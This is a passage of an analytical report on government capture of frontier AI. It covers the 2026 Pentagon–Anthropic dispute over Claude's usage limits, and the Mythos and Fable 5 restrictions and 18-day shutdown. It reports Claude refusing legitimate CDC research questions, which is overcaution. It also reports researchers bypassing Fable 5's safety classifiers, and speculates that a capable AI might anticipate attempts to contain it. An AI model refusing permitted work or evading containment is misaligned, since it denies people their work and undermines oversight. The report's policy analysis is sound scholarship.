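### Which features predict capture

| Case | Value to the government | Who could supply it | How visible it was | Result |
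|---|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic weapons, 1946 | Very high | The government itself | Public law, secret work | Kept |
| US biological weapons, 1969 | Low beside nuclear weapons | The government itself | Public decision | Given up |
| Soviet biological weapons after 1972 | High enough for officials to break a treaty | The government itself | Secret | Expanded |
| Clipper, 1993 | High | Many firms and individual programmers | Public proposal | Failed |
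| PRISM, from 2007 | High | A few large companies | Secret until 2013 | Access gained |

How valuable officials thought a technology was at the time explains much of this pattern. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar biological weapons but drew opposite conclusions about their value. Rivalry alone does not explain why states kept some weapons and gave up others, because the United States faced the same rival when it kept the atomic bomb and when it gave up biological weapons. Rivalry mattered more when a state had no way to deter a rival's weapon except by keeping its own.

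The US government sought access to communications through both Clipper and PRISM. Clipper failed because it needed millions of people to choose a product that had many substitutes, while PRISM succeeded because it needed only a few companies that already held the data and had to obey American courts. Secrecy also helped PRISM, because users who did not know about it could not object or move to other services.

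Judging by these features, governments seem likely to capture closed frontier models, which are valuable and come from a handful of companies. Models whose weights are already public look much harder to capture. But five famous cases cannot give a reliable probability, and they leave out the many technologies that governments never tried to control.

### Where AI differs

People who want to nationalise AI often cite the Manhattan Project, while campaigners for international limits cite weapons agreements. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War*, for example, cites the Baruch Plan. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works comparing AI with nuclear technology, argues that such comparisons can be useful even where the two differ, because we can learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

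In 1946 Congress was mainly deciding which part of the government should hold a technology that the government had paid for. Frontier AI belongs mostly to private companies, which can refuse government demands and go to court, but Yahoo's defeat shows that such resistance may fail without the public knowing. AI is also already used across the economy, so a ban on private ownership like the 1946 Act's would do far more damage today.

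Model weights are far easier to copy than bombs. Soviet spies stole designs from the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still had to build the plants and produce the fissile material. A spy who stole a model's weights would have the finished product and need only enough chips to run it. Encryption software was also easy to copy, but one programmer could write it, whereas frontier AI is very expensive to create.

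Because weights are easy to copy, many proposals focus on the advanced chips that AI needs, treating them somewhat like uranium. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear energy depends on specific materials that are unevenly distributed. In 1946, planners thought uranium was rare enough for an international authority to control every mine, but by the 1950s, Summerscales writes, prospectors had found too much of it for that to work. Controlling chips could similarly become less effective if developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer of them.

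AI may also act by itself. Bombs and encryption chips have no goals. Anthrax can spread without anyone intending it, as it did in Sverdlovsk, but it cannot anticipate an attempt to contain it, as a sufficiently capable AI might. The precedents are therefore useful evidence about whether governments want dangerous technologies and can obtain them, but almost no evidence about whether an AI would obey the government that took it.

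The value of nuclear weapons also levels off. Zaidi and Dafoe note that once a country can retaliate after a surprise attack, more bombs add little, so rivals can reach a point where they can safely stop building them. They see no obvious equivalent for AI. A government that had captured one system might therefore still want a more capable one.

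## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the uses of Claude

In 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, publicly refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to compel the company, then declared it a danger to national security. One federal court found the declaration illegal, but a month later another court upheld it under a different law.

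The most detailed account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out mostly undisputed facts.

### From classified networks to a blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of national security models with fewer safeguards than the commercial Claude. A monitoring program scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but only by contract. Anthropic could not see how officials used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the ban.

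The Pentagon did not treat these terms as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, Al Jazeera reported that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

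The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to Anthropic's rivals too.

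Anthropic gave different reasons for its two refusals. It said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. A better model might remove that objection. Its objection to surveillance was also partly about reliability, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But the company also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and a better model would make that problem worse.

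On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the Pentagon was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

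The threat to use the Defense Production Act came closest to capture. The Pentagon already had Claude and wanted different terms, so priority for government orders would not have been enough. If Claude's training had made it refuse some tasks, Anthropic might also have needed to train a new version, in which case the government would have been ordering a product that did not exist. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so no court had to decide whether the act reaches that far.

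Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened criminal consequences if the company did not help. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred every company that does business with the US military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this wider boycott. On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, sent new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

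OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time of the break. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. Amodei was criticising a competitor, but the value of such a layer does depend on who controls it. A layer that the Pentagon could order removed would restrain it very little, while one that OpenAI controlled would give OpenAI the same power to cause refusals that worried the Pentagon about Anthropic. By June, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, Michael said that the Pentagon had finished about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic and was installing OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini on classified networks.

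### What lawful surveillance already includes

"All lawful uses" is a broad demand partly because the law does not clearly prohibit mass surveillance. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires a warrant for a search, but companies hold much of the information an agency might want about people. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that callers have no constitutional protection for the numbers they dial, because they have already shared them with the phone company. In 2018, in *Carpenter v. United States*, it held that police need a warrant to demand a week or more of a phone's location records.

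Agencies have argued that the 2018 ruling does not cover data they buy. Many phone apps record their users' locations, and data brokers sell those records to customers including advertisers and governments. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told a senator in 2021 that it bought phone location data, including data on Americans, and did not think it needed a warrant. The NSA, also part of the Pentagon, confirmed in 2024 that it bought records of internet traffic within the United States. Agencies can also read public posts, and they hold some Americans' messages through PRISM. The Pentagon's intelligence rules require an authorised purpose for collecting information about Americans, but they count data that anyone can buy as publicly available.

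Each of these sources reveals more when combined with the others. A location trail has no name on it, but a phone's overnight location usually reveals an address, and other records link that address to a name. Browsing records and public posts may then reveal an illness, a religion or attendance at a protest. An analyst could always do this for one suspect. As an illustration, if each profile took an analyst an hour, a million profiles would take 500 analysts a year, at 2,000 working hours each. If a model could do the same work for a dollar a person, they would cost a million dollars. US law mostly regulates how an agency obtains each record, and much less how it combines the records it has, so the cost of labour has been an important protection.

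Ordinary software has combined databases for decades. Language models can also interpret what they read and follow up leads without waiting for instructions. But they make mistakes. If a model flagged 1% of a million innocent people as suspicious, officials would have 10,000 of them to investigate.

The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's ban on using Claude for mass surveillance, but this does not prove that it planned any such surveillance. The ban was weak protection because Anthropic could not detect a breach. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that Americans' privacy should not depend on private negotiations between the military and an AI company. Guariglia blames Congress for not passing safeguards.

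### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argues that an elected government should decide which lawful military operations to carry out. Voters can remove a president and Congress can outlaw a military practice, but the public has no such power over Anthropic's executives. If every supplier chose which lawful operations its products could support, commanders would have to plan around many different policies. Michael gave an example in a court declaration, saying that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. As Lin noted, this was an offer to relax the policy, but officers would still have needed a supplier's permission during an operation.

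Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The two sides disagreed about whether declining to sell a product for some uses amounts to making such a decision. A refusal doesn't stop a military operation if other companies offer similar models, but it could effectively veto one if Anthropic's model were far better than every alternative. The Pentagon's argument therefore gets stronger as one developer's lead over the others grows.

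The Pentagon also argued that a model that may refuse requests is unreliable in combat. It relied on two incidents, according to the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had suggested that a possible military operation would break Claude's terms of use.

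Both incidents look like weaker evidence in Lin's order. The refusals that the government cited there came from the commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic worked to fix them once it knew. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the disputed operation, and Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection. Still, the CDC refusals show that training can make a model refuse legitimate work that nobody meant to block, which would be much worse to discover during a missile attack than in an office.

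Michael still called the company a risk on 20 November. In a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who is in the military's supply chain "besides weapons developers". He was describing a much broader refusal than the two bans Anthropic had insisted on in the negotiations.

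### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and both cases concerned the same refusal.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
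| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes, and the Pentagon had no real evidence of one | No |
| Could milder measures have worked? | Hegseth said they could not, but gave no reasons | Hegseth could reasonably choose a "clean break" |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, it should have had one before the penalty | Yes, a chance afterwards was enough |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
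| Result | The designation and the wider bans were unlawful | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and contract work |

The only justification the government gave Lin to review was a four-page memo by Michael, which claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government had dropped that claim by the time of the ruling. A deployed Claude model does not change, Anthropic cannot access it, and the Pentagon tests every new version before using it. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future model. Lin replied that many technology suppliers could try this, that the government had no specific reason to suspect Anthropic, and that stubbornness over a contract did not make the company an adversary.

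The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was a way to "manipulate" the product, whatever the motive. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press article *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the judges worried a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". They also deferred more to the government than Lin did. Steptoe explains that they asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

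Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that because the phrase "or otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts, it should cover only similar acts. The majority's reading is very broad. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that it could cover any software company able to cut off a customer who does not pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether it would also cover a logistics company that refuses to send its staff into a war zone without enough protection.

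The two rulings are compatible on what the statutes mean. The D.C. judges said they had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case, because the statute in that case is worded differently. But the courts disagree about why the government acted. The D.C. majority noted that the Pentagon had done business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy, and concluded that the refused contract term was the cause. Lin noted that the penalties came a day after Amodei's public statement, and that Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown.

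Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. majority, because Anthropic could have avoided the designation by signing. Lin inferred from a later government filing that signing would not have helped, but what Hegseth said at the time is better evidence. But the contract term does not explain the scale of the response. Trump's order covered agencies with no military role, and Hegseth's boycott covered business unrelated to the government. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion from Pentagon work. Both courts may therefore be right about the measures they reviewed, if the refusal to sign led to the exclusion and anger at public criticism led to the rest.

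Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Such requests rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also thinks Anthropic's chances are better than usual.

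### Contract dispute, retaliation or attempted capture

The episode began as a contract dispute. Armies buy most equipment without the manufacturer deciding how they may use it, and the Pentagon accepted the limits set by law. In a preliminary injunction ruling in March 2026, Judge Lin wrote that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the Pentagon could have bought from someone else, and that the court would not decide who should set the limits on military AI. The wider bans went far beyond a change of supplier, and there is strong evidence that they were retaliation.

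Parts of the dispute also fit the definition of capture. The Pentagon wanted restrictions lifted for itself but not for ordinary customers, and it threatened to compel the company. If it had used the Defense Production Act and won in court, it would have controlled the military's use of Claude against Anthropic's wishes. But after Anthropic refused, the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude and left it available to the public. The dispute took place largely in the open, and the government filed its full record on the public docket. A government trying to capture the model would more likely have kept using it and kept the terms secret.

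The government still valued Anthropic's technology. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reported that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. The NSA began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, within weeks of the designation. The episode supports the claim that governments want powerful AI with as few restrictions as possible. It is weaker evidence about how they would treat an AI that endangered them, because the Pentagon's main worry was that Claude would refuse orders.

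Surveillance was the only method of information control at stake in the dispute. The Pentagon did not ask Anthropic to change what Claude told the public, so getting everything it asked for would not have given it influence over what citizens read.

### What the courts and the refusal achieved

Seventeen days after Anthropic sued, Lin suspended all the measures before her, and her ruling in August made the relief permanent. Anthropic had feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the penalties stood, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. In November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, the largest such sale on record. The lawsuit also forced the government to reveal its reasons and drop the ones it could not support, whereas Yahoo had lost its challenge over PRISM in secret.

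Neither court could give Americans the protection that Anthropic had wanted in its contract. Both accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find suppliers that didn't impose such restrictions. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's ban while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the judges described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and did not want to manage military purchasing during a war.

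Anthropic's refusal delayed the Pentagon by some months and drew attention to the issue, but it could not stop a buyer with other options. Suppose three companies make models that are good enough, and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing. All three then refuse only one time in eight. Once the first has refused, the government has a 25% chance of failing, but if punishing that company lowers the others' chance of refusing to 20%, the government's chance of failing drops to 4%. A penalty can therefore be worth imposing even if the punished company never gives in. Real companies also influence one another toward refusing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, who wrote in a personal capacity while their employers were supplying the Pentagon.

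While the D.C. ruling stands, the next company to refuse will face a greater legal risk. Henderson wrote that a contractor in Anthropic's position must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Anthropic had enough other business to survive that designation, but a smaller company that depended on defence contracts might not.

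## The Mythos and Fable models: government use, restriction and an 18-day shutdown

The closest real test so far of how a government treats a dangerous AI began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model it considered too dangerous for general release. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk about a month earlier. Over the next three months, the NSA used the model, the White House objected to giving it to more organisations, and a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw the next version from every customer for 18 days.

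Claude Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them, and the fear was that it would do this for criminals or foreign spies. The case therefore tests only one kind of danger, and does not show how governments would treat an AI that its makers could not control.

### A model for about fifty organisations

In tests, Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Finding flaws also helps defenders, who can then repair them.

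Anthropic therefore offered the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the initial group of roughly 50 organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. But The Next Web reported that a few unauthorised people from a private online forum got access to the model on the day of the announcement.

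Many government agencies wanted Mythos despite the Pentagon's designation. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), an administration official said that every agency "except War" wanted to use Anthropic. The official cited the Department of Energy, which worries about Chinese attacks on the power grid. Axios reported that the NSA, although part of the Pentagon, was already one of about 40 organisations with access to Mythos, of which Anthropic had named only 12.

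The NSA used Mythos for attack as well as defence. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the Financial Times reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help it use and customise the model. The newspaper's sources did not know whether the engineers had helped with any operations. By August, officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) were calling the agency's use "experimental". The NSA was testing the US military's defences and looking for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A former senior official said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament", reflecting the same fear of a rival that drove much of the earlier calculation about capture.

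The White House also supported a separate contract between Anthropic and the NSA. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* reports that the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved it. The draft contract barred the model from processing Americans' data and left out the phrase "any lawful use", which the Pentagon had insisted on. The government had a practical reason to be flexible, because intelligence agencies had too few of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, while Mythos could run on older ones.

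The NSA was therefore close to giving Anthropic much of the protection against surveillance that Hegseth had refused. The Pentagon could replace Claude with other companies' models, but the NSA had no ready substitute for Mythos. Anthropic's advantage may not last, because the White House has approved $9 billion for new chips, though Congress must still vote on it. Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether an agency was obeying a clause in a classified contract.

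### The White House objects to more users

In late April Anthropic planned to give Mythos to about 70 more organisations, bringing the total to about 120. The White House opposed this because more users meant more chances of misuse, according to The Next Web. Officials also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve 120 organisations without making the model work less well for the government. An Anthropic spokesperson denied this in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, saying "Compute is not a constraint".

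The argument about capacity is the clearest sign of capture in this case. It makes sense only if the government's use of the model matters more than other people's. If Anthropic had been short of capacity, companies would have gone without a tool for repairing their software so that government agencies, including one that breaks into foreign networks, could keep ample access to it.

But the evidence for this motive comes from anonymous officials, and the White House was also reasonably concerned about misuse, since unauthorised users had already gained access. A government can also have legitimate reasons for wanting priority. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders first in an emergency, and the NSA was partly using Mythos to protect military networks.

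The objection did not last, and on 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed adding. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the additions came from 15 countries and brought the total to about 200. A government determined to keep the model for itself would probably not have accepted this.

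The government did not share access evenly among its agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, still lacked Mythos on 21 April, Axios reported. It got full access only in about the second week of June, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The NSA therefore had the model at least seven weeks before CISA got full access. Anthropic chose the original users, so this gap does not necessarily show that officials cared more about spying than about defence.

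### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if it looks harmful. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got past them in a minor way would reach only harmless material.

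Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, according to *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's* (Nolan, 2026). *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that officials phoned Anthropic at 1:15 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw its most advanced models. Anthropic asked what the danger was, and at 5:21 p.m. it received an export control order from the Commerce Department.

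The order came in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence to supply either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, Americans included. Its older models stayed available.

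| Date | What happened | Customers with access to the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5) and Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls | None |
| 19 June | Some NSA analysts learn that they will lose access to Mythos | None, apart from any NSA access not yet ended |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department allows a partial return of Mythos 5 | Over 100 approved US companies and federal agencies |
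| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls | The same organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | The public again, with stronger safeguards |

The bypass looks like a weak reason for such a drastic step. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results. Some officials called Amazon's document misleading for the same reason, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Commerce Department had also tested Fable 5 and found no significant concerns. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, because no safeguards are perfect.

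The government may have had other information. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass, although their evidence was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company. Officials also had to decide quickly, and a mistaken pause is easier to reverse than a successful attack.

The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided the order. David Sacks, who had recently left his post as the administration's AI czar, said Amodei had refused to fix the problem. A person briefed on Amodei's conversations said Anthropic had been happy to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if Amodei was willing to talk but would not withdraw the model first.

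An administration official gave Axios a different reason for the restriction, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. Senator Mark Warner had said, citing the head of the NSA, that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Another official later said that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was part of an authorised security test.

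### Why the NSA lost access

On 19 June, a week after the order, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose access to Mythos. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) attributes this to the export controls. The agency's red teams, which test networks by attacking them with permission, had authority to use Mythos only through Project Glasswing, and they lost access when Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 from all its customers.

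The NSA most likely lost access to Mythos as a side effect of the Commerce Department's attempt to stop foreigners from using it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, NSA officials had no part in the decision. The Pentagon's designation does not explain the loss, because the NSA had been using Mythos for two months despite it. The evidence also does not suggest that officials had decided the model was too dangerous for their own spies.

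It is less clear why Anthropic did not make an exception for the agency, whose staff would have been easy to identify. Axios reported that Lutnick's letter also required a licence for domestic transfers of the models. If so, making an exception could have exposed the company to criminal penalties.

During the shutdown, the government probably still had Mythos Preview, the model that had caused the alarm in April. The order did not cover it, so CISA could keep using it, and one of Defense One's sources thought that parts of the NSA might still have earlier versions under older arrangements.

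The episode shows that a dispute between the company and a different department could end the NSA's access. The contract the White House supported could make the agency less dependent, especially if it put a copy of the model on the NSA's classified networks. In a similar dispute, the public might then lose the model while the NSA kept it, which would look much more like capture.

### The return and Anthropic's commitments

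Talks between Anthropic and the Commerce Department led to a partial reopening on 26 June. Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but did not mention any change for Fable 5 (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The partners included over 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, and the public still had access to neither model.

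Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the government withdrew a model that was already well protected in order to make its safeguards slightly stronger.

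On 30 June, the day the controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- Early access: before the broad release of a model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, government partners can test the model and its safeguards, with help from Anthropic's staff.
- Information: Anthropic will tell the government about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response, and provide its threat reports before publishing them.
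- Joint research: Anthropic will create teams to work on shared government priorities and set aside a significant amount of computing capacity for government testing and research.
- A common standard: Anthropic will work with the government and other developers on voluntary security and testing standards for the whole industry.

Anthropic and the government had already been doing some of this work for nearly two years. None of the four commitments gives the government the model's weights or a formal veto over a release. But a company that has just lost its best product for 18 days has a strong reason to treat an official's objection as a veto. According to Nolan, an administration official told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. Yet the executive order the president had issued on 2 June made such reviews voluntary.

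OpenAI's behaviour suggests that other companies understood the message. In late June it limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners at the administration's request, without any legal order. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, criticised this kind of government discretion in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, saying companies would have to "perform for decision makers and hope they make the cut".

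### Capture, shutdown or safety regulation

The case for calling this capture is based mostly on who got access first. The NSA had Mythos before most of the country did, the White House wanted to protect the government's share of computing capacity, and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5. By July the government also had a promise of early access to future models. But Anthropic itself had designed the system that gave trusted organisations a more powerful version than the public, and private companies benefited from it too. The government did not ask Anthropic to weaken any safeguards, and it lifted the controls after 18 days, although it could have used them to keep the models for itself.

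The events of 12 June were a shutdown for the public. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The order shows that the US government can make a company withdraw a popular AI within hours. But no official seems to have wanted to shut the model down permanently. Sacks hoped that Fable 5 would return as soon as possible, and the official who spoke to Axios expected the lockdown to last weeks. Anthropic still had the weights, so the model could easily come back.

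The outcome most resembles ordinary safety regulation, since Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and the models returned. But the procedure was a poor fit, because the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes, did not explain its concern in writing, and used an export law to settle a safety question. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent, fair process set out in law.

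Retaliation may also have played a part. The administration had been attacking Anthropic for months, and on 13 June Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 support his denial, since officials had no similar quarrel with OpenAI, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's.

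The government was also divided. The Commerce Department restricted a model that the NSA was using, the Pentagon was fighting the company in court, and the White House was trying to repair relations with it. The strongest evidence for capture comes from April, when officials worried about their own use of the model. The June order looks more like a hasty attempt at safety regulation. Both episodes increased the government's influence over who may use the most capable models, whether or not anyone planned it.

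Foreign governments noticed this influence. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that AI infrastructure is as essential as electricity and warned that others can shut off infrastructure they control. A licence requirement for foreigners therefore gives the United States power over its allies as well as its enemies.

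### From cyberattacks to unwelcome information

In June, the government said it was concerned about cyberattacks. The changes Anthropic described concern cybersecurity, and there is no sign that officials asked for different answers about politics. The NSA is interested in foreign networks for spying, which can support information control, but the draft contract would have kept the model away from Americans' data.

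The writer Ben Werdmuller argues in *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* that the government could use the same power against information it dislikes. People increasingly rely on AI models for knowledge but cannot inspect how the models produce their answers. An authoritarian government might consider some true statements a threat and hold back a new model on security grounds until the developer changed how the model describes the world.

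The June events show how this could work. An official objects to a model, citing national security, but gives few details. The developer loses money every day the model is unavailable, so it negotiates. It adds a filter, and the model becomes available again. Ball and Hackemann consider filters one of the easiest ways to change a model's output. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, but a political filter could work without any notice.

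Going to court might cost a developer more than complying. Suppose that a delay costs it $20 million a day and that the change officials want would cost it $100 million in lost customers. Anthropic waited 17 days for its first court order against the Pentagon. A wait that long would cost the developer $340 million, so it would save money by agreeing to the change even if it was certain to win. But if the change was a secret political filter and the public found out, perhaps from employees, the loss of trust could cost the developer much more than $100 million. This gives developers some reason to resist, but less if officials ask for small changes.

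Political censorship would also be harder to defend than a cybersecurity measure. CAISI, Amazon and other companies could test whether the bypass worked, but no technical test can show that an opinion endangers national security. Officials who wanted to censor would have good reason to keep their criteria vague. Lutnick's public explanation was similarly vague. According to Bove, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with US interests.

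Werdmuller thinks that the government and the companies could prove their innocence only by publishing the models and the whole training process. For a model like Mythos, that would also give attackers the abilities people were worried about. Outside researchers could do a weaker check by asking a model the same political questions before and after a pause. They had three days in June to record the first set of answers from Fable 5, but no chance to do so for GPT-5.6 because the government intervened before its general release.

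## US steps toward reviewing, buying and owning frontier AI

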